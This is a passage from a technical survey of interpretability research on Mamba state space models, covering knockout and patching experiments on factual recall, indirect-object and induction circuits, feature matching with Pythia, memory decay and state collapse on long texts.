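For the fourth experiment, Sharma and colleagues wanted to repeat attention knockout, a test that Geva and colleagues had used on transformers. It blocks the link from one token to another by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax. The obvious counterpart in Mamba is to delete one token's term from the unrolled sum behind the hidden attention. When they tried this, the model could often still use the token they had meant to block, both in copying and in factual recall.

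This is because the short convolution also carries the blocked token's information into the next three terms of the sum. Because of the SiLU after the convolution, one can only approximate the blocked token's share of those terms, as LaTIM later did.

They settled for a blunter intervention. Before the convolution, they replaced a token's values with averages over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which hides the token from all later ones. They did this in windows of ten layers for 700 facts:

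- Hiding the tokens outside the subject, which specify the relation, lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50% in the early-middle layers.
- Hiding the whole subject did the most damage in two places, the very early layers and layers 43 to 48.
- Hiding only the last subject token hurt most around layers 20 and 21, and again in the later layers, though less than hiding the whole subject.

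This fits the transformer account well. The first layers assemble a name from its tokens, the middle layers add facts at its last token, and the SSMs in layers 43 to 48 carry the result to later tokens, which matches where patching had located the transfer. But the intervention also changes what each block computes at the hidden token itself, so the damage around layer 20 need not come from lost communication between tokens. The intervention also hides a token from every later position, so it can't show that information moves directly from the subject to the final token.

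### Mamba Knockout

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) returned to the intervention that Sharma and colleagues had abandoned. They zeroed the hidden-attention entries from chosen source tokens to the final token, in windows of nine layers, and left all other links intact. For Mamba-2, they did the same in each head's single matrix. They used 672 CounterFact prompts that every model in their main comparison completed correctly. They tested three sizes each of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, along with Falcon-Mamba, and used Llama 3 and Mistral models as further controls.

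One result held everywhere. Blocking the subject tokens in the layers somewhat past the middle clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. The final token therefore does read from the subject's position in Mamba, which the blunter test could not establish. The other results varied:

| Blocked source | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation tokens | matter most in the very early layers | matter in the later layers | matter in the later layers |
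| First token of the prompt | matters | little effect | little effect |
| Final token to itself | little effect | a drop, then a sharp rise in the last layers | no strong dependence |

Endy and colleagues say that their straightforward method works despite the convolution. This is plausible for the subject, because they blocked all of its tokens together, which also removed much of the leakage from one subject token to the next. The relation results are harder to interpret. In their example "Beats Music is owned by", the filter at each of the last three tokens still covers "Music". Blocking the relation tokens in a Mamba model therefore also removes some information about the subject, which doesn't happen in GPT-2. This could explain part of the difference in the first row.

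The rise in the last row surprised Endy and colleagues, who leave it unexplained. When they cut the final token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. The intervention may simply make the model more confident in its first choice, which was always the right answer because the test used only prompts that the model already completed correctly. Running the test on prompts that the model gets wrong would show whether the intervention favors the right answer or just the model's first choice.

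They also sorted the channels by how slowly their state decays. Blocking only the slowest third, from the subject to the final token, did about as much damage as blocking all channels, while blocking the fastest third did almost none. The small effect of the fast channels follows almost directly from the recurrence, since their state retains little of the subject by the end of the prompt. The large effect of the slow channels is a more useful finding because it narrows the search for the channels that carry facts.

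Window size affects comparisons between models because a nine-layer window covers 14% of Mamba-2.8B's layers but 37.5% of the smallest Mamba's. The same test disrupted the smallest model much more, but with smaller windows its pattern looked more like that of the larger models.

### Does left-to-right prediction cause the pattern?

Sharma and colleagues conjecture that predicting text from left to right produces this localisation, whatever the architecture. They argue that a model processing "Michael Jordan" can't identify which Michael is meant until it reaches "Jordan", so the end of the subject is the first point where it can retrieve stored facts about him, any of which may be useful from then on. They expect future left-to-right architectures to show the same pattern.

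Comparing Mamba with Pythia can't show whether reading order creates the early site, since both models process text from left to right. Masked diffusion models allow a better test because they use context on both sides when filling in masked tokens, so every token of a name can draw on the whole name. If reading order created the early site, it should be missing in these models. But Park and Jo found it in both of their main diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA, again at the last subject token and mainly in the early-to-middle MLPs. Dream is weak evidence because its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, and it may have inherited the site. LLaDA doesn't have this problem because its developers trained it from scratch.

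However, patching at this site has a much weaker effect in the diffusion models. The table gives the peak effect as a percentage of the lost probability, for facts on which the models were about equally confident.

| Probability of the right answer in the clean run | Llama-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76 | 19 | 66 | 41 |
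| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

Editing gave similar results. In both diffusion models, it worked best at the last subject token but still worked well at the first, as expected if each token of a name has access to all the others.

So left-to-right prediction isn't necessary for the early site, and the conjecture is too strong if it means that reading order alone creates the site. Reading order may still concentrate recall at a place where models would tend to do it anyway, though it is unclear why they would. A model trained from right to left would provide a sharper test, because the bottleneck should then move to the first token of the name.

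The conjecture also concerns only the position of recall, and the component responsible for recall at that position differs even among transformers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 transformers in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* In GPT and Llama models, patching at the last subject token pointed to the early MLPs, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen it pointed to early attention. Their first attempt to confirm this failed because severing the early attention layers barely reduced the effect. When they instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, attention again mattered more than the MLPs. Park and Jo also found that early attention contributed in a larger Qwen model, but the MLPs remained the main site.

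## Indirect object identification and other circuits in Mamba

The factual-recall experiments show roughly where a fact enters the residual stream, but not how the layers combine to produce an answer, which circuit analysis tries to explain. A circuit is a part of a network that can perform a task by itself, ideally with a known role for each component. A common test case is indirect object identification, in which a model completes a text such as "Then, Anna, Ben and Clara went to the office. Clara and Anna gave a ring to". The answer is "Ben", the only name that appears just once.

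Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how the transformer GPT-2 small solves a version with two names. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, and its main route has three steps:

1. At the second mention of the repeated name, some heads attend to the first mention and record its position.
2. At the final token, S-inhibition heads pick up this record and reduce the attention that later heads pay to the repeated name.
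3. Name-mover heads, also at the final token, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The circuit alone reproduced 87% of the full model's margin between the right and the wrong name. But removing all the name movers from the full model reduced the margin by only 5%, because backup heads took over. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports the same components in GPT-2 medium. But Adhikari, in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with only two heads that solves a symbolic version of the task perfectly, so there is no reason to expect Mamba to have a counterpart for each of GPT-2's heads.

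### Layer 39 of Mamba-370M

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the circuit in Mamba-370M, the smallest Mamba model that does the task well, with about 96% accuracy. The model has 48 layers, numbered from 0. They used prompts with three names because results with two were misleading. For patching, they paired each prompt with a version in which replacing a name changes the answer. For example, replacing "Ben" with "David" makes "David" the answer.

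They tested the importance of the layers in several ways:

- Patching: they replaced one layer's input at one token with its value from the changed prompt. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects.
- Ablation: they set one layer's output to zero. Again, layers 0 and 39 were the ones the model could not do without.
- Blocking communication between tokens: they fed every layer's short convolution with values from the changed prompt, so that no layer could pass on information specific to the original one. They then restored one layer at a time, always the one that raised accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 always came first. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set, while layer 0 was absent from 82% of them.

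Layer 0 therefore seems to prepare each token for the later layers without moving information between tokens. The role of layer 15 is less clear. It was in every set, but ablating layers one at a time did not mark it as especially important, perhaps because other layers can compensate for its loss when the rest of the model is intact.

This kind of search finds one small set of layers that suffices, but other sets may also suffice. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* gives an example from Mamba-2, where two sets of 254 heads with only 13 in common had similarly large effects when removed. It recommends running a second search with a different method, then ablating the components on which the two searches disagree. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not do this, but their tests work in different ways and all point to layer 39.

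### Names arrive one token late

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso plotted how long each token's contribution lasts in the recurrent state of layer 39 and found that the lasting contributions came from the tokens right after the names. Either an earlier layer or the convolution in layer 39 had moved the names forward by one token.

To find out, they patched the convolution's output in four parts, one for each token that the filter covers. If an earlier layer had moved "Ben" to the next token, the part for the current token would have mattered at that position. Instead, the part for the previous token mattered, so layer 39's own convolution shifts the names.

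They also noticed that the weights for the token three places back are all zero in this model, probably because of a bug in the training code. The filter therefore reaches back only two tokens.

Patching the recurrent state of layer 39 showed that the state holds the relevant information from the token after the changed name to the end of the prompt. Patching the layer's output had an effect only at the final token. Layer 39 therefore works much like the name mover heads in GPT-2, except that it reads the names from its recurrent state instead of attending to their tokens.

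### Overwriting one name with another

If layer 39 represents names in a simple way, it should be possible to swap one name for another. To test this, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the SSM's input at the token after the name over 50 to 100 prompts, separately for each name and each of the five places where a name occurs. In a new prompt, they subtracted the current name's average and added another name's. This changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time. Replacing the whole activation with the other name's average worked less well.

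Averages from any of the first three places also worked in the other two, but they were much less compatible with averages from the fourth and fifth places, where a name occurs for the second time. The model therefore represents a repeated name differently from a first mention by the time the information reaches layer 39's SSM.

The convolution in layer 39 is unlikely to cause this difference. In the example, the third name, "Clara", and the fifth, "Anna", both follow "and". The tokens after them differ ("went" and "gave"), but the tokens after the first three names also differ, and the averages for those names are interchangeable. An earlier layer, possibly layer 15, must have marked the repetition.

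The interchangeable averages also suggest that Mamba differs from GPT-2, whose S-inhibition heads rely more on the position of the repeated name than on the name itself. Layer 39 may instead represent the name without its position. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso note that the model could instead store positions and be able to correct wrong ones.

They conclude that the SSM of layer 39 stores the names linearly, but the experiment supports this only for the SSM's input. The write vector and the step size also depend on that input, so adding two names together in the input would not simply add them in the state. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still relies on this study for its account of the task in Mamba and repeats the claim about the state.

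### What edge attribution recovered

To find the connections between layers, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used edge attribution patching. It estimates the effect of patching a connection from one layer to a later one as

(change in the earlier layer's output) · (gradient of the score with respect to the later layer's input)

where the change is the difference between the two prompts. The estimate covers all connections at once, so there is no need to run the model separately for each. They calculated it for each token position, averaging the gradient over several steps between the prompts, and kept the fewest connections that gave 85% accuracy.

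In the resulting graph, almost every earlier layer sends information to layer 39 from almost every name. Layer 39 affects the output directly and through layers 43, 45, 46 and 47. Removing all of layer 39's outgoing connections except those at the final token lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. A separate search inside the layers, which ignored token positions, again showed that the convolution shifts the names.

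The graph confirms that layer 39 is a bottleneck but reveals little about the layers that feed it, because it doesn't show what any of its connections do. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not explain what the earlier layers exchange, how the later ones turn the result into a prediction, or why information about the names moves by one token.

It is also unclear how layer 39 selects the unrepeated name. Since the recurrent state is a sum, the second mention of a name could cancel the first, leaving only "Ben". One could test this by checking whether the two mentions write to the state in opposite directions.

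### Matching features in Mamba and Pythia

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same width, tokenizer and training data. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer of both models, without starting from a task. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary had 24,576 features.

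They ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature with the most strongly correlated activations. The average correlation was 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, whereas single neurons hardly matched. For comparison, the average was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. For over 60% of the features, the match in Mamba was about as good as the match in the second Pythia model.

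Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in layer 6 of 12 in Pythia tended to match one around layer 12 of 24 in Mamba. Repeating the comparison with a small RWKV model gave similar but slightly lower correlations.

These numbers may overstate how similar the models are. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, which two models reading the same tokens are almost certain to share. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba but only 295,000 in the second Pythia, which makes a high maximum correlation more likely in Mamba. Two models can also have the same features but compute them differently.

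### An induction circuit in one layer

Wang, Ge and colleagues therefore also looked for an induction circuit in Mamba-130M. They used random sequences that contain a pair A B and later repeat A, after which the model should predict B. In a second run, they replaced B with another token, and they patched each layer's recurrent state just before the repeated A. The table gives the change in B's logit, its score before the softmax, for the layers that matter most.

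| Distance between the two A's | Layer 12 | Layer 17 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | +0.63 | −9.65 | −2.02 |
| 32 tokens | +0.79 | −8.73 | −1.48 |
| 64 tokens | −2.18 | −10.16 | −0.99 |
| 128 tokens | −1.94 | −8.44 | −0.66 |

Layer 17 clearly has the largest effect. Wang, Ge and colleagues name layer 20 as the only other notable layer, but layer 12 had a larger effect than layer 20 at the two longer distances.

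They next patched the SSM's input in layer 17 at single tokens. At B itself, this did nothing. At the token after B, it lowered the logit by 9 to 17. Patching the convolution's input showed that the information comes from both A and B. The convolution therefore brings the pair together one token after B, and the SSM stores it there. (The paper's text places this at B in one passage, but its measurements show the later token.)

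As in the small recall models, one layer does both steps of induction. Wang, Ge and colleagues call the one-token delay in storage the "off-by-one motif". In a preliminary test of indirect object identification in the same model, names also entered the SSM one token late.

### Is the shift always the same mechanism?

Arora and colleagues usually found a similar delay in small Mamba models trained on associative recall, but the circuit Koren and colleagues describe has no such delay.

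| Model and task | What the SSM stores | Where it enters the SSM |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-370M, indirect objects | a name | one token after the name |
| Mamba-130M, indirect objects | a name | one token after the name |
| Mamba-130M, induction | A and B | one token after B |
| Small Mamba models, recall (Arora and colleagues) | a key and its value | usually one token after the value |
| Simplified Mamba layer, recall (Koren and colleagues) | a key and its value | at the value |

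Induction in Mamba-130M and recall in Arora and colleagues' models very probably use the same mechanism. In both, the convolution joins two neighbouring tokens for the SSM to store, and it does so at the same point. The delay is not necessary, since Koren and colleagues' circuit works without one using a two-token filter, but it seems to be common with wider filters.

The indirect-object results are less clear because there is no pair to join, so a layer could store "Ben" at the "Ben" token itself. Waiting for the next token might help the layer tell whether a name is complete, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's plots are evidence against this. For names of several tokens, the lasting contribution came right after the first token, before the name had ended. The delay is also not limited to the released Mamba models, since Arora and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

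So the convolution causes the shift in both kinds of task, but possibly for different reasons. To test this, one could identify the channels of layer 39 that carry the shifted names, remove the previous-token part of the convolution in those channels, and check whether induction also gets worse. Testing Mamba-3, which has no short convolution, would show whether the shift depends on that component.

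### Transcoders and a "hunger" feature

The shift also matters for tools that trace circuits automatically. *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, a 2026 blog post, adapts transcoders to Mamba. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that learns to approximate a component's output from its input, so that a few interpretable features can replace it. Researchers usually apply transcoders to the MLP in transformers, but Mamba has no separate MLP, so a MambaCoder approximates the whole block.

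This loses some information because the block's output also depends on its recurrent state, while the MambaCoder takes only the current token's residual vector as input. The MambaCoder can represent information from earlier tokens only if a lower layer has already moved it into that vector.

To trace a feature back to an earlier token, the method multiplies each channel's hidden-attention weight between the two tokens by the channel's input at the earlier token and by the feature's sensitivity to the channel. It assumes that the convolution only rescales each token, so it cannot reveal a one-token shift. If the convolution shifts "eat" to the next token, the method attributes the feature to the wrong token.

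The example comes from a four-layer Mamba trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After "I'm so", the model predicts "excited". If a sentence about eating toast for breakfast comes first, it predicts "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 becomes active. Artificially activating this feature after "I'm so" also changed the prediction to "hungry", and activating it during story generation led to stories about food. The method traced the feature back through channel 920 of layer 0 to the word "eat".

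The intervention is good evidence that the feature promotes "hungry". It does not test whether "eat" activates the feature through channel 920, because the feature was switched on directly. Testing that would require removing the contribution of "eat" in channel 920 and checking whether the feature stays inactive. The result also covers only one feature in one very small model, and that feature was not compared with others of similar strength.

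### Modular addition

Modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, is another standard test case. Small networks trained on it often grok, meaning that they fit the training examples first and begin to solve new ones much later. In an informal experiment of about 20 hours, a stripped-down Mamba that had to decide whether a sum was divisible by a prime also grokked. As it did, its gate activations became more synchronised across inputs and seemed to differ between even and odd sums. The reason for looking at parity was mistaken, since an even number can be divisible by an odd prime, as 14 is by 7. The experiment included no intervention to test whether the model used these patterns, and the simplified model had only one state update. It is weaker evidence than the hunger feature because it shows that grokking can occur in a Mamba-like model without explaining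 how the model adds.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) gives a much more complete account of an older kind of recurrent network, with a tanh nonlinearity instead of a linear state. The network learned to compute the remainder of a + b after division by 113, using the method previously found in a one-layer transformer. It represents each number n by cos(ωn) and sin(ωn) for a few frequencies ω, and combines them into cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)). The frequencies are multiples of 2π/113, so numbers that differ by 113 have the same representation, and the network needs no separate step to take the remainder.

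This network used six frequencies. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, but removing three lowered it to 87.3%, four to 28.3%, and all six to chance. The frequencies are therefore causally important but partly redundant, so removing only one would have wrongly suggested that it was irrelevant.

A Mamba layer could use the same method because

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

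and its read step already multiplies the state, which can hold the terms for a, by a vector that depends on the current token, b. Whether trained Mamba models do this is unknown. Rangamani's frequency ablations would be a suitable test.

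## Memory decay, state collapse and the first-token sink

In the indirect-object prompts, layer 39 of Mamba-370M had to hold three names for about a dozen tokens, whereas a fact near the start of a long document has to survive thousands of updates to the same state. The fact can fade, and this fading is easy to calculate. But many recurrent models stop working properly on texts much longer than those they were trained on, and researchers disagree about why.

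### How decay adds up

Every update multiplies the old state by a decay factor, so the share of a token's contribution that remains is the product of all the factors applied since that token. If each factor is 0.99, 37% remains after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. To keep 37% over 2,048 tokens, the training length of the original Mamba models, the factors would have to average about 0.9995.

Mamba's decay factor is exp(Δₜ a), so the product is the exponential of a sum:

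Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ ⋯ Aₛ₊₁ = exp(a (Δₛ₊₁ + … + Δₜ))

How long a token's contribution stays in the state therefore depends on the total of the later step sizes and only indirectly on the number of tokens. A token with a step size near zero adds almost nothing to this total. Because Bₜ = Δₜ bₜ, it also writes almost nothing to the state, so the layer in effect skips it. With a = −1, a thousand tokens with a step size of 0.01 leave about 0.005% of the earlier state. If 900 of them have a step size of 0.0001 instead, the total falls from 10 to 1.09 and 34% remains.

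*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if all decay factors lie strictly between 0 and 1, a token's influence on later outputs falls at least exponentially with distance, whatever the weights. It also reports that the logarithm of this influence fell linearly with distance in Mamba models of several sizes, both before and after training. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) also reports a strong recency bias, using a score calculated from A, B and C.

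The theorem allows both fast and very slow decay, because the rate depends on the largest decay factor the layer can produce. If that factor is 0.99, a token's influence halves every 69 tokens. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) that some Mamba-2 heads keep more than 99.7% of the first token after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, losing half would take nearly two million tokens.

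Whole models do show a recency bias, though. Wang and colleagues hid a false statement in long documents and asked Mamba-Codestral-7B to retrieve it. The model did better when the statement was near the end, while position made no difference for Mistral-7B, a transformer. They also trained models to classify images from a sequence of 1,024 pixels. Noise on the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while noise on the first 32 cut it only to 65.8%. The transformer lost more accuracy when the noise was at the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that a late instruction could override a system prompt more easily in an SSM, but they did not test this on language models.

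### Measuring and extending the reach

The effective receptive field of a layer is the stretch of earlier tokens that noticeably affects its output. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, measured it by averaging the distance to each earlier token, weighted by the size of its entry in the hidden attention:

mean distance = Σ |wₗⱼ| (l − j) / Σ |wₗⱼ|

Here l is the last token and the sums run over all tokens j up to l. In the three-token example of hidden attention, the last row was 1.10, 0.12 and 1.00, which gives (2 × 1.10 + 1 × 0.12)/2.22, or just over one token.

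Ben-Kish and colleagues trained small models on different context lengths and tested them on longer ones. The mean distance grew with the context, but the share of the context it covered dropped sharply. To find out why, they examined a Mamba-130M they had trained to find a five-digit passkey in 2,000 tokens. In layers 16 and 17, which have the longest reach, the sum of the step sizes grew much faster than the length of the text. Constant step sizes would make the sum grow in proportion to the length, so the step sizes must have risen. In layer 16, the step sizes marked the passkey clearly within the first 10,000 tokens and became noisy after that. The layer was therefore computing its step sizes badly, in addition to the ordinary decay over a longer distance.

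Their remedy, DeciMamba, needs no retraining. In the layers with the longest reach, it ranks tokens by average step size and passes only the highest-ranked ones to the SSM. This extended passkey retrieval from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. When a model trained to find the right document among 11 was tested with 100, DeciMamba raised accuracy from 5.7% to 37.0%.

*LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) works with channels instead of layers. It distinguishes local channels, which carry information only from nearby tokens, from global channels, which carry it across the whole training length. In the global channels, the method skips every token whose step size is below a cut-off, leaving the state unchanged. It sets the cut-off so that the remaining step sizes add up to about the total for a text of the training length. As a result, a 16,000-token text causes no more decay than a 2,000-token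 one.

The table gives scores for Mamba-1.4B on some tasks from LongBench-E, a benchmark of long documents, in percent.

| Method | Average of 13 tasks | Code completion | Trivia questions | Finding a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 8.4 | 16.4 | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| DeciMamba | 13.4 | 39.0 | 29.7 | 5.4 |
| LongMamba | 17.3 | 46.3 | 40.6 | 4.8 |

LongMamba doubled the average score but hardly improved passage retrieval, the task that most obviously requires long-range recall. Code completion, which can rely heavily on the preceding lines, improved most. Much of the gain may therefore come from keeping the model functional on long inputs. LongMamba did improve long-range recall in at least one hybrid model, Zamba2-1.2B, raising the share of needles it found in 32,000 tokens of essays from 0% to 73%.

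The division into local and global channels is also loose. For Mamba-1.4B, Ye and colleagues count a channel as global if it keeps more than 10⁻³⁰ of its old state over the training length, so a global channel may retain practically nothing of the first token. They chose this threshold because it gave the best score on LongBench-E, so the number of global channels is weak evidence of how many carry distant information.

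### Deeper models and over-smoothing

A model can also extend its reach by adding layers, because each layer can pass information a bit further. Wang and colleagues trained Mamba models with 16 to 72 layers. With contexts of 8,192 tokens, deeper models did better up to a point and then got worse. With 2,048 tokens, models of more than 48 layers did worse than those with 16. (The released Mamba-2.8B has 64 layers, so the limit may depend on model size and training.)

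They attribute the decline to over-smoothing, in which the vectors for different tokens become more and more alike. A recurrent state is a kind of running average, and averaging removes differences. They proved that the largest difference between two states is at most

1 − A_minᵀ⁻¹

times the largest difference between two inputs, where A_min is the smallest decay factor and T the length of the text. If A_min is 0.99, this factor is 0.63 for 100 tokens but 0.99996 for 1,000, so the theorem guarantees almost no smoothing in long texts. It also assumes that the decay factor and the step size add up to at most 1. A Mamba state number with a = −1 never meets this condition: a step size of 0.1, for example, gives 0.905 + 0.1. The measurements are better evidence. In a Mamba with 1.4 billion parameters, the differences between tokens shrank faster from layer to layer than in a Pythia transformer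 of the same size.

Wang and colleagues propose fixing one state number's decay factor at 1, so that it does not decay, and another's at 0, so that it holds only the current token. On associative recall with 256 pairs, this raised a four-layer Mamba's accuracy from 33.5% to 81.6%. With two layers, fixing only the first factor at 1 raised accuracy from 36.0% to 56.4%, while fixing only the second at 0 made almost no difference. But a state number that does not decay keeps accumulating as the text gets longer, and recall tests of this length would not show whether that causes problems.

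### State collapse

Chen and colleagues found that Mamba-2 fails abruptly on texts beyond its training length, a problem known as state collapse. Most of the released models retrieved passkeys almost perfectly within 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000, they did poorly or failed completely, even when the passkey came shortly before the question. Their predictions of ordinary text also deteriorated. Decay alone would not explain the failures on recent passkeys, because it would make a model lose only distant facts.

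Chen and colleagues say the released Mamba-2 models were trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, say 2,048. Gu co-developed Mamba-2, so the lower figure is more likely to be right. If it is, the models could still find passkeys at about four times their training length.

Chen and colleagues also found that the mean and variance of some heads' states in Mamba-2 370M rose steeply beyond the training length, mainly because of a few outlier channels. Lin and colleagues saw something similar in a small RWKV-7. However, Chen and colleagues used a prompt consisting only of newlines, and *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* reports that many Mamba-2 heads respond unusually strongly to newlines. The increase could be weaker in ordinary text.

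Their explanation is that the model never learned to forget. When the state is large and the training texts are short, interference between stored tokens stays tolerable even if the layer keeps everything, so training doesn't teach it to discard anything. On longer texts, the interference becomes too strong.

They tested this by making the model forget more, without retraining it. One method multiplied the decay factor by 0.9999 at every token and the write by 0.75. The 0.9999 factor alone removes 56% of a token's contribution over 8,192 tokens and 96% over 32,768. Another method subtracted the decayed state from r tokens earlier, which leaves exactly the contributions of the last r tokens. Both methods reduced the failure.

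These results don't establish that too little forgetting was the cause. An older method by another researcher, also called LongMamba, helped too, even though it shrinks all step sizes, which makes the layer forget less and write less. The sliding window would also help under other explanations, because it returns the state to the kind that occurred in training.

### Never learned to forget, or never saw such states

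Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose the unexplored-states hypothesis. A model computes each output from the current token and state. The tokens in a long text are much like those in a short one, but the states may be unlike any that occurred in training, and the model may not be able to use them. In the released Mamba-2 130M, for example, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between tokens 2,048 and 8,192.

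To test the hypothesis, they continued training for 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, and changed only the state from which each sequence started. Normally this is all zeros. They tried four replacements:

- Random noise slightly helped a model with 370 million parameters but not those with 780 million and 1.3 billion.
- Noise with the mean and variance of real final states helped the two smaller models but not the largest.
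- The final state of an unrelated sequence, a method they call state passing, made all three models work on texts of 32,000 tokens.
- The final state of the preceding part of the same text worked about as well.

The models did better the closer their starting states were to those that occur in practice. With 500 training steps, state passing extended the models' range from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

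| | Chen and colleagues | Buitrago Ruiz and Gu |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the collapse | The state is so large that the model never had to forget | The model never trained on the states that long texts produce |
| Main test | Force more forgetting; vary the training length | Change only the starting state |
| Remedy | Train on longer texts, in proportion to the state size | Start training sequences from realistic states |

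Both groups regard the collapse as a kind of overfitting, and both found that it gets worse with more training. As Chen and colleagues trained a model on 512-token texts, its passkey accuracy rose on texts up to that length but fell on longer ones. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that a small Mamba-2 began to fail on long texts only after training on more than 7.5 times the data usually considered optimal for its size.

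They differ on whether the training texts must be long. Chen and colleagues report that the required length grows linearly with the state:

required length = 5.172 × state size − 4.469

with the length in thousands of tokens and the state size in millions of numbers. The fit is almost perfect but rests on at most five models. For the 780M model, with 19.3 million state numbers, it gives about 95,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues could not confirm this, since the model still failed at the training lengths below 128,000 that they tried and they lacked the resources to go further.

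Yet state passing fixed the same 780M model with sequences of 2,048 tokens. The contrast is somewhat smaller than it looks, because only one sequence in ten started from a zero state and each final state builds on the one before. A passed state would typically contain traces of about ten sequences, or 20,000 tokens, which is still far below 95,000. Chen and colleagues also used a different standard, requiring a stable loss up to a million tokens.

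This standard has another weakness. Chen and colleagues say that a model has learned to forget if its loss on these very long texts never exceeds twice its maximum within the training length. That test measures only whether the model collapses, so a model that had simply become familiar with fuller states would also pass. The unexplored-states hypothesis therefore explains the training-length results just as well, and it also explains why short sequences can suffice. After state passing, the states were larger than before at almost every position, yet the model no longer failed. This also favours the hypothesis, because it shows that large states are evidently harmless if the model has trained on them.

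Forgetting may still be part of how state passing works. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared a model's predictions from a full text with its predictions without the first t tokens. They measured the change with Effective Remembrance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the removed tokens had no influence and 1 if they changed the prediction completely. In texts of 8,192 tokens, removing the earliest tokens changed the predictions of Mamba-2 1.3B considerably. After state passing, distant tokens had much less influence.

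A model that ignored old tokens would also predict ordinary text well, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu included tasks that require recalling distant information. After fine-tuning with realistic noise on 2,048-token sequences, the 780M model found passkeys perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues trained a 370M model on longer texts and got nearly perfect results at the same length. In both cases, the text surrounding the passkey is easy to ignore. On copying, where every token matters, state passing raised accuracy only from 27% to 47% at three times the maximum training length.

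### What the state loses first

Even within the training length, a state keeps some kinds of information better than others. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trained a second network to reconstruct text from Mamba's hidden states. The reconstructions lost the most information on tokens related to mathematics, names of organisations and non-standard dialects of English.

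These tokens are also hard to predict. If a state has lost a word such as "of", the second network can often fill it in from the surrounding words, but it can't do this for a digit in the middle of a number. Poor reconstruction may therefore reflect unpredictable text as well as selective forgetting. The effect on a user is similar, because the state most needs to keep the tokens that the model can't predict from context.

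Apparent forgetting can also be a failure to store the information. Yarden and colleagues replaced the numbers in their phonebook with 20 professions and trained probes to read the correct profession from the recurrent state after its entry. The probes did better, and succeeded from much earlier layers, when the word "target" marked the entry. Decay can't explain this difference, since the distance from the entry to the probed state was practically the same with or without the marker.

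Training data probably matter too. Mabrok and Zafari tested three models, and content words had more influence than function words only in a Mamba-2.8B trained on the SlimPajama dataset. The other two included the standard model of the same size.

### The first token as a sink

The first token is often an exception to the general decay. In transformers, many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token even when it carries little information. The usual explanation for this attention sink is that the softmax makes the weights sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to read has to put its weight somewhere. Mamba has no softmax, but Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in Falcon-Mamba-7B. They sampled 200 channels per layer and counted those whose hidden attention was concentrated on the first token.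 The proportion rose with depth, and the first token dominated in the last layers.

They also offer a theory. It treats the depth of the model as continuous time and each token's normalised vector as a point moving on a sphere. In the simplest version, all channels share the same step size and decay. The first token then stays where it is, because it can read only itself. The second token moves according to

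dx₂/dt = w₂₁ · (the part of x₁ perpendicular to x₂)

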